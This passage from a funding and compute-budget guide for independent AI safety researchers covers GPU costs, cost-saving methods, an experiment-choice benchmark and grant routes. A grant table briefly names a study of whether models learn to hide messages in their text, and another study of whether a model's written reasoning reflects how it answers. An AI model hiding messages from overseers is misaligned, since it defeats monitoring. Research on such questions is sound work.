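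- *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which tests claims about what individual parts of a model do, needed 60 to 80 A100-hours for all its reported experiments. At Runpod's current price that is $130 to $175.
- The 600 GPU-hours that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used, exploration included, would cost about $2,600 to $3,200 on H100s or H200s.
- *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which trains replacement components to make a model easier to interpret, used 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours, or $5,300 to $6,300, without counting exploratory runs.
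- *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) used about 4,000 GPU-hours in all, which would cost around $17,500 at the H100 price.

The cheapest and most expensive of these both study models that anyone can download, but their costs differ because of how they measure. The cheapest mostly passes prompts through a model once and reads the result. The most expensive, the steering study, generates and grades 100 answers for every setting it tries, on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

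A researcher with a salary can probably pay for a first paper on small models, as long as the method doesn't involve much text generation or training. Reinforcement learning and sweeps over large models generally need a funder. A low budget can limit what even a successful project shows. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of another group's machine-learning result, spent about $24 on four training runs and did everything else on a laptop. It trained for ten passes over the data instead of the hundred in the original code, because a longer run was "outside our means", so it couldn't establish what happens with more training.

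The fellow's view also reflects the value of time in a short programme. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well people and AI models choose experiments, values an expert's time at $119 an hour, enough to rent an H100 for 27 hours. Someone with 12 weeks and a mentor should spend money on compute to save time, while someone working at weekends can let one GPU run overnight.

### Does running in parallel cost more?

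The fellow's main advice was to spread a sweep over many machines, which adds little to the bill except setup time. Each new machine took him two to six minutes to set up. If the provider charges for that time, setup adds 7% to 20% to the cost of a 16 GPU-hour sweep on 32 machines, and at most about 1% on two.

Renting eight machines for two hours is a good compromise, since setup then adds at most 5%. This assumes that the sweep consists of short, independent runs, because a single eight-hour run can't be split into 32 pieces this way.

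Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer series of experiments gives a researcher more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next, whereas more GPUs only allow more experiments per round. Someone who launches 32 runs at once has to choose all 32 before seeing any results. To benefit from running them in parallel, the researcher has to use the time saved for another round, which spends the budget faster. Four 32-run sweeps a day cost about $280 on H100s, compared with $70 for one overnight.

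### How to spend less

The largest savings come from answering a question with a cheaper method. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) recommends trying the cheapest methods first. The researcher starts by sending 10 to 100 messages to a model in a chat window, then adds examples to the prompt, then generates several answers and keeps the best. Fine-tuning comes next, and reinforcement learning is a last resort. Keeping the best of several answers is good preparation for reinforcement learning because it shows which answers score highest. If those answers are bad, the researcher learns, without training anything, that the scoring is wrong.

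When a run is necessary, Perez suggests a smaller model, LoRA, shorter prompts and shorter answers. A test set of 300 to 1,000 examples is often enough. He also recommends keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that one can run overnight and the researcher can plan the next during the day. The models he names are now old, but the order still makes sense.

Sometimes a better measurement lets a project skip most of its text generation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues wanted to know whether inserting a concept made their model more likely to answer "yes". In one condition, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Detecting that increase by sampling answers would take roughly 39,000 answers per condition. Instead, they read the probability of "yes" directly from the model, which takes a single pass per prompt.

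When a project has to generate text, batching (processing many prompts together) reduces the GPU time needed. A GPU that generates one answer at a time spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for dozens of answers at once. Programs such as vLLM batch prompts automatically.

Avoiding repeated computation also saves money. The software behind *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* stores the result of every setting, so a later search can reuse it. API providers offer a similar saving through prompt caching, charging less for text that a model has recently processed. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to make better use of caching, which cut the API cost of their experiment-choosing agent about fivefold with no loss of performance. The simplest way to benefit is to put the unchanging part of a prompt first.

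Early stopping saves money on runs that are clearly failing. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of Moshi's compute, and 13% of the runs used nearly 89% of it, so the few largest runs deserve the most attention. Before a large run, the researcher can set a rule for the script to enforce, such as "stop if the loss is above 2 after 20 minutes". The rule should be based on earlier runs, since some methods start slowly and then improve.

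Spending caps limit how much money an unnoticed problem can waste. The early-2026 fellow suggests starting with about $100 on each service, which is also a cheap way to compare them. Agents also need limits on the number of steps and the time per step, because an agent stuck in a loop keeps adding to the token bill.

Choosing better experiments reduces the exploration multiplier. *TasteVal* gives each participant a research problem and 40 hours on one H100. Participants only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI coding agent writes everyone's code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37) as the best human expert on each task, so it needed less than half the GPU time to reach the same score. In the illustrative budget, halving the exploratory work would lower the multiplier from 6 to 3.5 and save $270.

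Some of the habits Jaffe and Sherburn observed are easy to copy. The strongest human experts first measured how much identical runs varied, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Humans also typically changed one thing per experiment, which made it easier to abandon a bad idea early. When Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down a predicted result and the conditions for stopping. It was about 1.4 times as efficient with this requirement, but the result is also compatible with no improvement.

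An AI model can therefore give useful advice on what to run next, and it costs little compared with a large project's GPU bill. However, the tasks in *TasteVal* had a clear score to improve, which many safety questions lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of both models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. One of the strongest, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so a researcher who takes a model's advice still has to pay for those repeats.

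## Who will pay for compute or provide it free?

A researcher who can't cover the budget alone has four options. A funder can include compute in a cash grant or reimburse approved spending, a company or programme can give cloud credits, and an institution can share its own machines. People without an institution usually do best with cash grants, because most owners of free machines want a university or a professor to support the application.

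| Route | Who may apply | How long it takes | What it can buy | Who bears a price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line in a cash grant | Often individuals | Days to several months | Anything in the agreed budget, from any provider | The researcher |
| Reimbursement | Usually members of one programme | About a week for approval and another for repayment | Only what the funder approved in writing | The researcher, who also pays first |
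| Cloud credits | Depends on the programme, often academics | Depends on the programme | One provider's services | The researcher, who can't switch to a cheaper provider |
| Someone else's machines | Mostly university research groups | Depends on the owner, and jobs may have to queue | Time on that hardware | The owner |

The last column matters more than it used to because GPU prices have risen. A $10,000 grant bought about 3,340 GPU-hours at Runpod's July 2026 price for an H100 SXM, but buys 2,280 at its December price. A researcher who received the money in July and started the main experiments in December would have lost almost a third of the compute.

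### Cash grants

EA Funds runs a fund for early-stage AI projects. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, individuals can apply at any time, and grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000. EA Funds doesn't specifically list compute among the things it pays for, but it does support technical research. The fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made more than 820 grants from 2017 to 2026, many of them to individuals. Older guides may still recommend the LTFF, but it closed in August 2026.

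The new fund has not promised a response time, and Lundin (2026), who heads it, warned applicants in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* to expect slower replies in the first few months. LTFF's median response time was 29 days in 2022 and early 2023, but a different team ran LTFF. An applicant should probably allow two or three months. Lundin also put the new fund's starting money at about $1 million, enough for 7 to 100 grants of typical size.

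Most of LTFF's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which evaluators rank projects and donors choose whose rankings to follow. The platform can pay individuals. *Lightcone Commons*, the launch announcement, put the first round at about $20 million. Applications stay open between rounds, which should come roughly every three months, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Someone who applies just after a round may wait about three months for a decision.

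LTFF's past grants are still a useful guide to what funders will pay for. The table shows some grants that included compute. The figures come from Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (2024), Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023) and *Grants*, a list published by ARM Fund, a newer fund with some of the same staff.

| Date | Money for compute | Project |
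|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $11,300 | Fine-tuning language models for an interpretability challenge |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $1,500 | Renting A100s to test whether models keep following instructions in unfamiliar situations |
| November 2023 | $2,000 | Testing whether models learn to hide messages in their text |
| November 2023 | $10,000 | A year of work on a training method meant to encourage prosocial behaviour |
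| January 2024 | $10,000, plus a $35,000 stipend | Independent interpretability research |
| Undated | $55,000 | Experiments on debate, in which models argue for and against an answer to help a judge |
| Undated | $200,000 | Computing resources for a new research group at Cambridge |

The $1,500 went to Joshua Clymer, who had never done a technical safety project. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund liked the proposal because it was cheap and tractable and addressed an obvious difficulty in alignment. At Runpod's current price, $1,500 pays for about 685 hours on an A100.

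These are only the successful applications. LTFF accepted 37% of applications from January 2022 to April 2023. It accepted 19% in the following 11 months, according to the version of the report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) on the fund's site. Both rates cover all kinds of applications, so they don't show whether compute requests did better or worse than others.

Manifund, another funding platform, can be much faster. It gives experts called regrantors budgets of $100,000 or more to distribute as they see fit. Grants to new projects are typically $5,000 to $50,000 and can arrive less than a week after a regrantor recommends them. Manifund (2025) names compute as a good use of these grants because researchers often need it quickly. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, but Manifund was still raising money for the 2026 programme when it published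 those figures, so it is worth checking which regrantors currently have a budget.

The largest relevant compute grant on Manifund's public record is the $200,000 that the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave for four alignment projects Ethan Perez was supervising in 2023. Eleven people worked on the projects full time, eight of them from MATS. According to Manifund's *4 different projects*, Aschenbrenner gave the money a couple of days after Perez told him that a shortage of compute and API credits was holding them up. Aschenbrenner expected it to last about two months, which comes to roughly $9,000 per researcher per month, slightly more than the $8,000 that MATS offered in autumn 2026.

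In October 2023 Perez reported that two of the projects had led to conference submissions and that there was enough money left for about six weeks. Aschenbrenner then gave another $200,000. The account's transactions on Manifund show both payments and a $100 donation.

Few newcomers can expect the same treatment. Aschenbrenner already respected Perez, and wrote that Perez's enthusiasm for the projects counted for a lot. Someone without that reputation can post a proposal on Manifund, but may never hear from a regrantor. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* points out that no funder is obliged to evaluate a given project, and that applications are public, so they can't include private information. The post argues for a rival fund, but both points follow from how the platform works. Contacting a regrantor who knows the subject is likely to work better than posting and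 waiting.

### Small reimbursements

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reimburses compute costs for current and past participants in its Technical AI Safety Project Sprint. It expects most grants to be $50 to $100 for a first experiment, then up to $500 once the project shows promise. The application takes under 15 minutes, and BlueDot usually replies within five working days. It processes most reimbursement claims within another five.

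BlueDot's funding can cover rented GPUs, API calls, hosting, and access to paywalled papers or datasets. It can't cover the researcher's time or a laptop, and it covers general subscriptions such as Claude Pro only in exceptional cases. BlueDot pays only for what it has approved in writing, so if a GPU becomes more expensive after approval, the researcher should ask for a higher limit before spending more.

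The example project in the previous section had a budget of $1,370, which is too much for BlueDot and well below the typical grant from EA Funds or Manifund. But both have made smaller grants. LTFF, which is part of EA Funds, funded compute requests of $1,500 and $2,000, and regrantors on Manifund gave Neuronpedia, now a widely used interpretability platform, its first $2,500. A researcher who also needs living costs can request them in the same application as compute, as the interpretability researcher with the $35,000 stipend did.

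### How to write the request

BlueDot wants applicants to explain briefly how the project relates to AI safety, which experiments they will run first and roughly what those will cost, and suggests using a language model to help with the estimate. Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI and other technologies, told applicants to its earlier *Secure AI Grant* programme to request the amount they thought appropriate and support it with "a clear budget and scope". The UK's AI Security Institute considers the amount requested and the reasons for it, along with the project's length and computing needs, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

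Perez's application shows how to connect a funding request to experiments. For each project, he described what the team had already found and what more compute would allow. One project tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches an answer. The team needed so much compute because the tests involve regenerating the reasoning many times, for example after inserting mistakes in different places. The public description doesn't break down the costs, but an applicant the funder doesn't know should.

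The rest of this advice is common sense, not funders' policy. Each budget line should name an experiment and show how its cost was calculated. For the illustrative project, the GPU line could read: "Comparison of five fine-tuning methods, three seeds each: 30 GPU-hours for final runs, rising to 180 with exploration and 216 with idle time. At $3 per GPU-hour, the total is $648. Runpod charged $2.89 per hour for an H100 PCIe on 2 December 2026." A reviewer can check every number, and either side can update the total if the price has changed by the time the grant arrives.

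Offering a smaller and a larger version also helps, because it gives the funder an alternative to rejecting the whole request. In the table, the smaller version drops two of the five methods. The larger one repeats the comparison on a model that takes four times as long to train. Its exploration multiplier is 2 because the method will already work by then.

| Version | GPU-hours | GPUs at $3 an hour | Storage and API calls | Total with 25% contingency |
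|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller: three methods | 130 | $389 | $330 | about $900 |
| Main: five methods | 216 | $648 | $450 | about $1,370 |
| Larger: five methods on two models | 504 | $1,512 | $650 | about $2,700 |

Applicants should state what each version can establish. If the smaller one can't answer the research question, leaving it out is better than accepting money for an experiment that will probably be inconclusive.

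Applicants should also mention other funding. One LTFF applicant in biosecurity found another funder for most of the grant period while LTFF was still evaluating the request. The applicant then asked only for the difference, and LTFF paid $17,000.

The researcher should also say in the request what will happen to unspent money. Reimbursement leaves nothing to return, and BlueDot tells people not to submit a claim. With a cash grant, the researcher can offer to return the remainder or ask permission to spend it on a named follow-up experiment. Zhang and colleagues describe a student who finished a degree early and didn't need the full grant, and they counted this as a saving for the fund. Returning money is therefore unlikely to harm a researcher's reputation, and the option to return it lets them budget honestly for contingencies.

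### Free machines and credits

The best-known free cluster for safety research belongs to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit. It had 256 A100 GPUs in late 2025. In September 2025, CAIS accepted new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. By November, its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed to everyone and described the programme as mainly for professors.

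In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was still giving new users access to its cluster, but only after their principal investigator (the senior researcher in charge of a project) had contacted the cluster's staff, according to CAIS's *Getting Started*. For an independent researcher, the realistic way to get access is to work with someone who already has it. Clymer may have done this, since CAIS lists a paper by him and three co-authors among the research its cluster supported.

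Government programmes also favour institutions:

- The UK lends time on its AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers. Businesses and other non-academic organisations can apply under the *AI open access call*, but they receive no money and have to state their project's costs so that the government can comply with subsidy law.
- A separate UK call, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, is limited to research groups at universities and public-sector research organisations. It also asks for previous experience of frontier AI research on GPUs.
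- The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024, has been for researchers at US institutions such as universities and non-profits. Someone working alone would need to join one of their projects.

The UK's Alignment Project is more promising. In its 2025 round, the AI Security Institute offered packages that could combine cash, compute credits and expert advice, and its guidance listed independent researchers as possible applicants. Applicants will need to check whether a new round is open.

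Anthropic's fellowship, a full-time programme of supervised safety research, has offered about $15,000 of compute a month, close to the $16,000 maximum that MATS offers for winter 2027. Both programmes make sense for someone who wants several months of mentoring, but not for someone who only needs GPUs for an existing project.

AI companies and cloud providers also give credits to researchers, though many of the cloud programmes require a university affiliation and the terms change often. Before committing more money, Aschenbrenner hoped that OpenAI would cover part of the API costs of Perez's projects. Applying for credits first is sensible for anyone whose budget is mostly API calls, because credits reduce the cash they need.

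Credits are worth less than the same amount of cash if the provider is expensive. At $4.50 an hour, $1,000 of credit pays for 222 hours on an H100. With $1,000 in cash, the researcher could rent the slower PCIe version from Runpod for 346 hours. Before planning a project around credits, it also helps to check when they expire and whether they cover GPUs.

### Should a funder buy the machine instead?

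Foresight Institute's 2026 call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, offered grants of $30,000 to $100,000 for "local compute", meaning machines that their users own and control. Foresight argues that researchers should rely less on rented compute because renting can expose data, prices are rising, and cloud companies or governments could divert the GPUs to other uses. Applications closed on 31 October 2026. Review takes about three months, so applicants should hear around the end of January 2027.

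The call was a poor match for a researcher who only wanted a private workstation. Foresight wanted clusters that others could copy and run at home, software to set them up, and a plan for distributing them widely. It required grantees to release their code, data and other outputs, and strongly favoured people who would work in person at one of its Nodes (bases for researchers). Successful applicants also have to provide an itemised budget.

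The security argument applies mainly to confidential data, and owners have to secure their machines without a provider's help. Unreliable access to rented GPUs is a problem, as the shortage in early 2026 showed. But a renter can often get 32 GPUs for an afternoon, many more than the few an owner has.

Rising prices were a good reason to buy a GPU earlier, but they are a weaker reason now that the cards themselves are so expensive. At November's price of $6,599 each, four RTX 5090s with a total of 128 GB of VRAM cost about $26,400, which leaves about $3,600 of a $30,000 grant for the rest of the machine.

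Four RTX 5090s can draw 2.3 kilowatts, which would cost about $4,000 a year at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, before any cooling. A standard 15-amp household circuit in the US can supply only 1.8 kilowatts. With electricity included, the $30,000 machine would have to run continuously for about 18 months before it cost less than renting four of the same cards on Runpod's cheaper tier, or eight months compared with Secure Cloud. The owner would also have to install updates, find faults and replace broken parts, and a failed power supply could stop every experiment at once.

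One researcher will rarely keep four GPUs busy for that long, but a group sharing the machine might. Foresight suggests connecting home machines to larger community clusters, or selling idle capacity through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies running AI models. Either could lower the cost, but selling capacity opens the machine to outside requests, which weakens the security case for owning it.
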